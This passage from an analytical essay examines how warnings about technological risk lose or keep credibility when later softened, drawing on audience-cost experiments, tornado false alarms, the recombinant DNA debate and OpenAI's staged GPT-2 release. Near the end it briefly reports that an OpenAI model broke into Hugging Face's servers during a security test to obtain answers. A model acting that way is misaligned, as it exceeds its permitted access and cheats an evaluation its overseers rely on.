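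Another criticism is that people draw conclusions about a leader's competence when the leader backs down. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) argues that participants make their own guesses about why the leader acted, which biases the standard design towards finding audience costs. Levy and colleagues asked about competence and found that views of it explained the penalty less well than worry about whether other countries would believe future American promises.

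The distinction between honesty and judgement also matters for AI developers. Officials who decide that a company misunderstood its own model in April may still think the company is honest but not rely on its judgement in June.

### Belief in the next promise

People can dislike a speaker and still believe what the speaker says, so approval is a poor measure of belief. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, measured belief directly. In May 2024 he asked 1,515 American adults to imagine that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also learned that the build-up could be seen as breaking the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. All respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments, from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

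The country did the same thing in both versions, so the experiment measured the effect of reminding people what it had said before. Sacks used the same tactic when he brought up Anthropic's lobbying in the argument over Fable 5.

For China, the reminder lowered the average rating by 0.40 points, and the share of people who thought they would believe its commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 points, which could have been chance. The same apparent breach therefore damaged a rival's credibility more than a friend's. An official who already sees a developer as an adversary, as some in the Pentagon may have done after Anthropic restricted the military's use of Claude, would probably hold an old quotation against it more than a friendly official would.

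Takei got weaker results when he asked whether people supported the country's change of policy, would work with its government, and trusted its government and its citizens. Only three of those eight comparisons showed a clear drop, and none showed that China lost more than Japan. Respondents could doubt a government's promises and still want to cooperate with it. Similarly, officials often doubt an AI company's promises while their own agencies use its models.

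Committing to a position makes a statement more believable only if listeners realise that the speaker would be penalised for backing down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatens a US military base and then does nothing. Participants expected disapproval among the leader's own people to be 28.6 percentage points higher than if the leader had made no threat. They expected almost the same penalty in a dictatorship as in a democracy, although citizens of a dictatorship have far fewer ways to impose one. People seem to assume that leaders are penalised for backing down without considering who would impose the penalty, so they may also overestimate what a company would lose by abandoning a warning.

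### Warnings that come to nothing

None of these experiments covers a speaker who predicts a disaster that does not happen. The best evidence on that comes from tornado warnings in the United States, because forecasters issue thousands of them and record how many are false (about three quarters).

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of local warnings that were false alarms, roughly the difference between a typical area and one with a fairly high share, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

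*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory study of false alarms. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. The researchers varied how often the program recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing. People made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly did not significantly affect whether they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved their compliance and decisions.

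*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such harm from false alarms in a survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people there said they would take shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would.

Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, whereas Lim and colleagues asked people how they respond to warnings, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. But casualty records cannot show why more people died in places with many false alarms, and those places may differ from others in ways the regression did not control for.

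The effect of false alarms also depends on whether people notice them. Lim and colleagues found that residents' beliefs about the local false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, and that people thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, did find some connection between local experience and beliefs. They also found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would respond to the next one.

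The burden of responding to a warning probably matters too. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, so it can be sensible even when three in four warnings are false. But restricting an AI model can cost a company and its customers a great deal, and officials who have done it once unnecessarily may be much more reluctant to do it again.

A failed warning could lead officials to think the stakes are lower and to trust the developer less. When the developer next calls a flaw minor, the first effect would make officials more likely to believe it, and the second would make them less likely to. The tornado studies do not show which effect is larger, because they measured responses to further warnings and not to an all-clear.

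LeClerc and Joslyn's result on probabilities suggests that developers could limit the damage to their credibility by stating risks as probabilities. A developer that gives a 10% chance of serious misuse has not been proved wrong if none occurs, and it can later lower the figure to 2% without appearing to reverse itself. If it had simply called its model dangerous, a later claim of low risk would look like a reversal.

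### Hazards that somebody averted

A tornado warning is clearly a false alarm if no tornado comes, because warnings don't prevent tornadoes. But a warning about an AI model may lead the developer to restrict it, software makers to fix their bugs and governments to prepare. If no disaster follows, the warning may have been exaggerated, or these precautions may have prevented a disaster.

A year without a disaster is weak evidence of whether a model was dangerous or its safeguards worked. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that a model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster within a year and that it has no chance at all. After a year without a disaster, the official should still give the first possibility a 47% probability. If safeguards would have cut the 10% risk to 1%, that probability should stay just below 50%. Critics who cite the absence of a disaster as proof of a false alarm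 are therefore claiming far more than the evidence allows, as are companies that cite it as proof that their safeguards worked.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In scenarios about hurricanes and oil drilling, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became complacent and took more risks, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The way someone describes a harmless outcome can therefore change how seriously others take the next hazard.

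A developer that wants credit for averting harm needs to show how close the harm came, for instance by publishing the attacks its filters stopped or the flaws software makers repaired. Doing so will keep the original warning credible, but will also remind officials why they might worry about the next flaw.

### Speaking against one's interest

Experiments since the 1960s support the idea that admissions are persuasive. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator*, had students read an interview with a convicted criminal about the powers of the courts. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for more lenient courts, which would have benefited him. When he argued for tougher ones, he was about as persuasive as a respected public official.

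Berinsky (2017), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, found a similar pattern in politics. He tested ways of correcting the rumour that Barack Obama's health-care law would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. The most effective correction came from a Republican, whose party opposed the law and stood to gain from the rumour.

In both experiments the speaker's interest was obvious, which is not true of an AI developer's warning. Each speaker also made only one statement. If the criminal had later denied a new charge, his earlier candour might have helped him, or listeners might have decided that he had been candid only to make the denial believable. A developer that warns of danger and later claims low risk is asking officials to trust the second statement because of the first, and neither experiment tested whether people do that.

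### From survey respondents to officials

Nearly all the participants in these studies were members of the public, and none judged an AI company. Takei, Moon and Imada give some reasons to think officials would react similarly. They cite a 2021 study in which an American public sample and members of Israel's parliament gave largely the same answers about what makes a country look determined. They also point out that experiments on officials tend to be too small to detect modest effects.

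The historical evidence is less encouraging. Takei and colleagues note that President Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis is a standard example of a leader tying his own hands, but that the record suggests the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, paid little attention to American domestic politics. They also cite research showing that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals. However, historical cases may understate audience costs, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid threats they might have to abandon.

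An audience that benefits from a reversal may not punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would penalise their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to gain. A developer's customers could also forgive a withdrawn warning if withdrawing it gets them a better model. Officials and critics would then impose most of the penalty.

Officials are also more likely than the public to have firm views on the policy in question. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or policies?*, told Americans that their leader had broken a trade agreement. People with no opinion on trade reacted to the inconsistency, but those who already supported or opposed free trade barely did. If officials behave the same way, a developer's old warnings will hurt its credibility most among those who have not yet decided how tightly to regulate AI. Those who have decided may quote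 the warnings just as often, but mainly to support what they already wanted to do.

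## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1979: scientists who warned and then reassured

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic experiments, including kinds that some of the eleven were working on. Three years later, several of them told Congress that the danger was small and that a new law would be a mistake. Enough time has passed to see what happened after they warned officials and then reassured them.

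In the experiments, researchers joined pieces of DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA. They might insert a toad gene into a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the gene every time it divides. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, where it exchanges genes with other bacteria. The scientists worried that an escaped laboratory strain might spread antibiotic resistance, toxin genes or DNA from a cancer-causing virus.

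### A warning with conditions attached

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, chaired the committee. In 1971 he had postponed part of his own experiment after another biologist objected to his plan to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*. The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxin genes or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write rules.

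The signers based their concern on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They could therefore say later, without contradicting themselves, that researchers had done one of these things.

The pause also delayed their own work in a very competitive field. That delay, an instalment cost in signalling terms, makes the warning better evidence of sincerity than words alone. But a scientist who stopped lost little ground if rivals stopped too, so the sacrifice was smaller than it looks.

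In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during most of the controversy, describes the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause. Maxine Singer, an NIH biologist who had helped start the debate in 1973, immediately asked him what had changed in the past six months.

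Participants at the meeting agreed that most experiments could resume with safeguards, and only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement. One safeguard was physical containment, which ranged from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The other was biological containment, which meant using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines along these lines for the researchers it funded.

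According to Time's *Doomsday*, the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but newspapers that had barely covered the subject began to print scare headlines. The safeguards may have added to the alarm, since airtight cabinets suggest that the organism inside is dangerous.

### The Cambridge hearings

In the summer of 1976, city councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up the question because Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, feared scientists might produce an incurable disease or, as Gizmodo quotes him, "even a monster!" At a hearing on 23 June 1976, which MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* recorded on film, he told the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room did not understand the abbreviations.

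On 2 July Berg (1976) wrote to the council in support of the research. He introduced himself as a pioneer of the technique and a leader among the scientists who had first raised concerns about it, using his earlier warning as a reason to trust him now. Five days later the council still voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended it by another three months.

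The city also set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor. Talbot, an NIH official, writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977. Even Vellucci voted in favour, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*.

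This was four months before the workshop that scientists would cite as the main reason they changed their minds. Cambridge had agreed to let the research go ahead under rules that its own residents had examined and the city could enforce, without accepting that the research was harmless.

### What changed the scientists' assessment

In June 1977 about 50 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether foreign DNA could turn *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in most of the experiments, into something that spread disease. The strain came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s, and laboratories had grown it ever since.

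According to *Legislating the Laboratories*, Sullivan's New York Times article from that summer, Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University's medical school replied to the NIH that the participants had agreed unanimously that K-12 "cannot be converted into an epidemic pathogen" by inserting DNA. Researchers at the workshop described tests in which human volunteers received such bacteria, and the results suggested that the bacteria could not establish themselves outside the laboratory. A more general argument was that a bacterium needs many traits to cause an epidemic, including the ability to survive in the gut, attach to its lining and pass to other people. An experiment usually added one gene or less to the thousands K-12 already had, so it was unlikely to supply them all.

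Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, provided further support. In 1974 he had argued for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee proposed. He then tried to make a version of K-12 so weak that it could grow only under special laboratory conditions, and in 1977 he reported that he had largely succeeded. Calvert's analysis of biased advisers suggests that officials should have given his reassurance extra weight because he had leaned towards caution, although by then he also had a stake in the strain he had made.

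Some of this evidence had been available since Asilomar, where two British scientists presented data suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that one of the conference's working groups had made similar calculations, but that the debate moved too fast for people to think about them properly. Ephraim Anderson, one of the British scientists, asked the group's members which of them had handled organisms capable of causing epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they all probably had too little experience.

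The molecular biologists who raised the alarm understood how to splice DNA but knew much less about how diseases spread. They revised their view partly because they had consulted people who understood this better. They did learn from those experts, but they could have learned more of it before 1974, and a suspicious legislator could reasonably ask why they had changed their minds just as Congress was drafting a law.

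Others also broadened Gorbach's finding as they repeated it. Talbot writes that experts agreed K-12 was harmless and could not become a pathogen. But a microbe that cannot start an epidemic might still make a laboratory worker ill, and a finding about K-12 does not establish how risky experiments with other bacteria or viruses are.

### How Congress received the reversal

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member national commission to license research and inspect laboratories. Most of the commission's members would have been people who had never worked in biological research. The House bill was milder and left more details to the health department.

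That summer 277 participants at two scientific conferences signed protests against the proposed legislation. In one protest, the signers declared that "no indication of actual danger has been uncovered". Watson complained that the debate had become "a surrealistic nightmare" of monsters and super bugs. Sullivan wrote that the people who had first warned of danger now almost wished they had not.

The scientists mixed evidence about risk with objections to outside control. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields) reports that the microbiologist Harlyn Halvorson pointed to experience suggesting that inserted genes either reduced the bacteria's ability to cause disease or left it unchanged. He also complained that the bill would "delegate too much authority to lay people". That complaint would apply however dangerous the research was, so a legislator could suspect that Halvorson would have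 opposed the bill whatever the evidence showed. Some scientists also had money at stake by then. Herbert Boyer, another signer of the 1974 letter, had co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco made matters worse by cloning the insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and started again with another plasmid, but the NIH learned of the breach only when a journalist called. At a hearing in November 1977, Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned Boyer and his colleague William Rutter step by step about the events and told them that if regulation followed, they would have brought it on their fellow scientists. The breach weakened the scientists' case that they could be trusted to regulate themselves, even though it harmed nobody and did not make K-12 any more dangerous.

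None of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. Talbot emphasises disagreement over their provisions, so their failure may not mean that the scientists had persuaded Congress. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported in 1978 that Kennedy was losing enthusiasm for his bill and that many influential senators disagreed with his opposition to full federal control of the standards. Kennedy and Stevenson had asked the health secretary whether an existing law could make the NIH guidelines binding on everyone. Two of the senators most involved were therefore still seeking compulsory rules almost a year after Falmouth.

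### Looser rules and a test in mice

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, about 18 months after Falmouth. The new version lowered containment requirements for most experiments and exempted those the agency considered least hazardous. Before issuing it, the agency explained its reasons in a 136-page published proposal, sent copies to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, led a more direct test of the original fear. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumours in rodents. Their team inserted the virus's DNA into plasmids and put the plasmids into a weakened form of K-12. They fed the live bacteria to some mice, injected them into others, and looked for signs of polyoma infection. This was a good way to detect whether bacteria could deliver a working virus to an animal.

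The live bacteria did not infect the mice. Some of the recombinant DNA did cause infections when the team purified and injected it, particularly DNA with two copies of the virus's genome joined end to end, but it was far less infectious than the virus itself.

Supporters saw in this result that the recombinant DNA infected mice far less readily than ordinary polyoma virus did, while critics saw a new route of infection, since ordinary bacterial DNA cannot give a mouse polyoma at all. In December 1979 a Harvard microbiologist on the NIH's advisory committee argued that the polyoma results were evidence of danger and asked the agency not to exempt most K-12 experiments. He added that weakened strains had survived in people better than expected, and that nobody had tested whether they passed genes to the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that dominate the gut. The NIH continued to loosen the rules.

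The historian Susan Wright, whose book *Molecular Politics* covers the controversy, has criticised the experiment's design. Grist relays her account of a meeting where scientists discussed what to test. One participant thought using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would be a political mistake, and another described the issue as "molecular politics, not molecular biology". If the organisers chose a test partly because they expected it to reassure people, its result was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

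Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours. Its claim that no major journal published the disturbing results is too strong, because *Science* published the team's mouse experiments and a study of tumours in hamsters in 1979. But the statement Grist quotes from an NIH press conference that year, "this form of research is perfectly safe", goes well beyond what tests of one virus in one weakened strain could establish.

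### Why the reassurance prevailed

The polyoma papers appeared after the first major relaxation, so they cannot have been the reason most scientists changed their position in 1977, though they did help to justify later changes. Their main advantage was that critics could read the methods and dispute the interpretation, as the Harvard microbiologist did, without having to guess what the researchers had found.

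Having a public body in charge of the rules probably mattered more, because officials did not have to choose between believing the scientists completely and banning the research. From December 1978 the NIH revised its guidelines about every three months, so it could exempt one class of experiments, watch what happened, then consider the next. It also brought in outsiders. Its advisory committee grew from 14 members, all scientists, to 25 by the end of 1978, and at least six of the 25 had to know about subjects such as law, ethics or public health. Each university's safety committee needed at least two members from outside the institution.

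The NIH was not neutral, since it funded much of the research it regulated. But its procedures let opponents see the reasons for each decision and object before it took effect, which made people more likely to accept the scientists' new information as a reason for the reversal.

By 1983, Talbot wrote, researchers in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and no actual hazard had emerged. A record like this can rule out fairly common dangers, but not rare ones. Suppose 1,000 laboratories had each worked for five years without causing an outbreak. If the true rate were one outbreak per 1,700 laboratory-years, the chance of that record would be only about 5%. If the rate were one per 100,000, the chance would be about 95%, so the record would be almost no evidence against a danger that rare. The record does show that the widespread harm people feared in 1976 did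 not happen, even after the NIH had removed many of the original precautions.

### Differences from AI

Berg and his colleagues were a loose group of mostly academic scientists who often disagreed in public. An official who doubted Berg could ask Curtiss, Anderson or the critics at Harvard, and many laboratories had K-12 and could test it themselves. By contrast, only Anthropic holds the evidence for much of what matters about its models' safeguards. An AI developer that copied the scientists' careful wording would still be asking officials to rely on tests that few outsiders could repeat.

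The biologists also had more time. The first major relaxation came eighteen months after Falmouth, whereas the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond in the Fable 5 dispute. And K-12 changed little from year to year, so each harmless experiment added to what people knew about the same organism, whereas a good record with one AI model is weaker evidence about its successor.

The Falmouth specialists mainly assessed whether an ordinary experiment could accidentally make K-12 dangerous. They could reasonably treat a long series of harmless experiments as evidence that it would not. A developer that calls a jailbreak minor has to consider people who are trying to cause harm and will keep changing their methods until one works.

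## GPT-2, 2019: a model withheld and then released

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research group, announced a language model called GPT-2, said that people might misuse it, and published only a much smaller version. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who had asked their whole field to pause, OpenAI held back only its own work. Nine months later it released the full model, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. No official had to act on either statement, but critics of AI companies were still citing the episode in 2026.

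### What OpenAI said in February

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening line, it would continue in the same style. *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (Knight, 2019) opens with a news report that GPT-2 made up, in which Russia declared war after Donald Trump accidentally fired a missile. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, the model produced reasonable text about half the time. It also repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

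OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses of GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. The evidence was mostly sample outputs that staff had chosen by hand but thought fairly representative. OpenAI had also trained the model further on Amazon reviews, so that a user could ask for a review with a particular star rating. Neither the samples nor the review experiment showed that anyone could use GPT-2 to deceive people on a large scale.

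The company attributed its decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it again in six months. It acknowledged that other researchers could build a similar model. It hoped that holding GPT-2 back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

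The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press, not from OpenAI's announcement. The next day, The Independent attributed it to the company in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* also presented it as OpenAI's own claim. When the full model came out in November, The Verge's headline was *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019).

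The difference matters because a company that was unsure whether to publish something can study it for nine months and then publish it without contradicting itself, while a company that declared it too dangerous has to explain how it became safe. OpenAI was partly to blame for the confusion, though. The digital-rights group EFF complained that the company had let a few journalists use the full model before it published the research, while academics still could not. One of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

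### Four releases in nine months

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called *staged release*, publishing increasingly large versions of the model with time in between to study each one. It also shared the larger versions privately with partners researching misuse. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three of the four sizes.

| Public release | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
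|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | Not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Synced (2019) dates the last release to 5 November. OpenAI said it was more inclined to publish the full model because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, which OpenAI itself had released in August. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can end up releasing a powerful model through a series of small steps, none of which looks alarming.

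The other findings were less reassuring. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked out the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. In the August post announcing the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". An extremism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that it could then generate propaganda for each ideology.

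OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the machine's posts and 95% of the posts people wrote. It will flag 95 of the machine's posts and 495 of the others, so people will have written about five in six of the flagged posts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system might need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. In this example, 99.9% accuracy would reduce that share to about one in eleven.

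OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases of this. It added that it could not know about every threat.

Together, these statements are a modest reassurance. OpenAI did not say that GPT-2 was harmless, and it published the evidence behind its change of position, including evidence against the change. That is more than Anthropic did when it declared Fable 5's safeguards robust in June 2026. OpenAI's explanation is weakest on imitation. By November other groups had released larger models, which reduced the benefit of holding GPT-2 back, but when it first decided to withhold the model, OpenAI already expected others to catch up.

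### Publicity or practice

In 2019, many researchers thought OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was overblown, and some called it a publicity stunt. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that one AI publication printed an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that OpenAI had listed general risks without a rigorous assessment, while denying other researchers the means to make one.

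EFF also objected to OpenAI calling its decision "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means that a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the software's maker has fixed it, then publishes. Nobody could issue a fix for convincing fake news, and OpenAI had not set a date for releasing the model. EFF argued that secrecy would make matters worse, because powerful organisations could build their own versions while everyone else did not know about the danger.

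OpenAI's defenders mostly argued that the field needed practice. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that if none existed they would have to create some. This defence holds even if GPT-2 was not dangerous, but the public had heard a warning about a particular model. A developer that treats a model as dangerous partly for practice should say so prominently, or people will regard the warning as a false alarm.

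Some people accepted the idea of staged release but questioned how OpenAI applied it. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the attempt at gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought staged release achieved little for a model that others could easily copy, though it might set a useful precedent.

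Huyen was right about copying. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Clark (2024), who had since co-founded Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 375* that fewer people would have copied the model if OpenAI had simply published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. Secrecy could not have lasted in any case, because training became much cheaper. Clark put the cost of training GPT-2 at no more than about $100,000 in 2019 and roughly $250 five years later, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the later figure at about $20.

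The precedent had some effect at first. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, adopted staged release, as did the Allen Institute, working with the University of Washington. AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. According to The Decoder, developers later preferred to add safeguards to their models and then release them. Staged release could also fail. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, but someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

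None of this settles whether OpenAI was sincere. The warning brought publicity, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, but a sincere warning about a striking new model would have attracted the same attention. Withholding the model is also weak evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI had no commercial product whose sales it could lose. It did lose goodwill among researchers, but a company seeking publicity might have accepted that in exchange for headlines. The best evidence of sincerity is the nine months of research with outside partners, some of which produced results that made release harder to justify. A company that wanted only attention would have had little reason to do this research, because it already had that attention in February.

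### What a quiet release can prove

Little seemed to happen after the full model's release in November 2019, and many people concluded that the warning had been wrong. But OpenAI's report of no misuse covered a period when the public had only the smaller versions and other groups' imitations, so it was much weaker evidence about the full model.

The value of finding no serious misuse also depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice it. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that people were seriously misusing the smaller versions. If OpenAI would have spotted such misuse 80% of the time, finding none should lower that estimate to about 17%. If OpenAI would have spotted it only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 41%. The 30% rate may be closer to the truth, because machine-written spam is not labeled as such and OpenAI's own detector was not reliable enough to find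 it unaided.

The years after November are better evidence. Anyone could download the full model and run it without filters or monitoring, so ongoing safeguards cannot explain the lack of a disaster. But those years do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February, before anyone had studied detection or larger rival models had appeared. People who wanted to generate propaganda in later years also had little reason to use GPT-2, because much better models were available.

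Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, wrote on X in 2025 that publishing the model immediately would probably have been fine in hindsight, but that this does not mean doing so would have been responsible given what people knew in 2019.

Clark was more critical than Brundage. He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI listed eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and that so far they had mattered less than he expected. He thought that perhaps the most disruptive use of language models was producing low-quality text to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. OpenAI had asked what an equally skilled organisation could do with GPT-2, but few such organisations exist. Misuse spread once products like ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone to use. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had run no experiments to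 support some of its claims, such as the one about impersonation.

The warning was broadly right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about their timing and probably their scale. Those errors are serious for anyone who has to act on a warning, since an official deciding whether to restrict a model this year needs to know when the harm will come. Clark's admission deserves some extra weight because it counts against his own past judgement. But it also partly served his interest, because he used it to argue against several policies, including licences for developing AI, that would also have burdened Anthropic.

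### How GPT-2 became the standard comparison

OpenAI itself later suggested that it had overreacted. In March 2025 it described its approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed this to an old belief that AI would reach human-level ability in one sudden jump. Brundage replied that this belief had played no part in the decision. According to Nolan, he also worried that the company was setting a standard that required anyone with a concern to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would delay a release. A month later, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, although its models by then wrote far better than GPT-2.

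The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, feared that people would remember only that OpenAI had looked silly, and not work out why the decision was a mistake. Much of the later commentary supports him. On 8 April 2026, just after Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, a user called surprisetalk (2026) resubmitted a 2019 article about GPT-2 to the technology forum Hacker News. The Decoder quoted OpenAI as having declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", which OpenAI never wrote. Anthropic therefore began at a disadvantage, partly because of a misquotation about another company's model.

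When Anthropic released a guarded version in June, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called it the same trick. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he noted that Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei had all signed the GPT-2 announcement before they moved to Anthropic, and he summed up their method as "Scare, hype, release." That overlap is a fair reason to ask whether they were exaggerating again. But an honest developer and a cynical one would both warn, add protections and then release, so a critic has to examine the evidence for the warning and the quality of the protections to tell them apart.

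As evidence, OpenAI had offered selected samples and a list of dangers it could imagine, whereas Anthropic reported flaws that Mythos had found in real software. The Decoder quotes the developer Simon Willison, who agreed that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to build buzz but expected that the caution was warranted this time. A commenter on *GPT-2*, a Hacker News thread started on 9 June (AbuAssar, 2026), took the opposite view, arguing that caution had been fairer in 2019 because nobody knew then what convincing machine-written text would do to society.

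In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a security test to get the answers. John Thickstun, an AI researcher who remembered being annoyed by the GPT-2 announcement, responded in The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story* (2026) that the company had been using talk of danger to advertise its power since 2019. He did not dispute the break-in, and called it remarkable evidence of the model's skill. A history of hype is a good reason to doubt a company's predictions, but a much weaker reason to play down an intrusion that its critics acknowledge happened.

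## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: calls for licensing, cautious risk ratings and wide release

In 2023, four years after it withheld GPT-2, OpenAI was selling far stronger models to the public through ChatGPT. That year its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the US Senate about future systems and said the ones already on sale were safe enough. He also asked for regulation, a request he later abandoned.

### Altman asks for a licence

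On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, transcript, 2024). Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, and Altman proposed three. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as tests of whether they could copy themselves and escape. Independent experts would audit the results.

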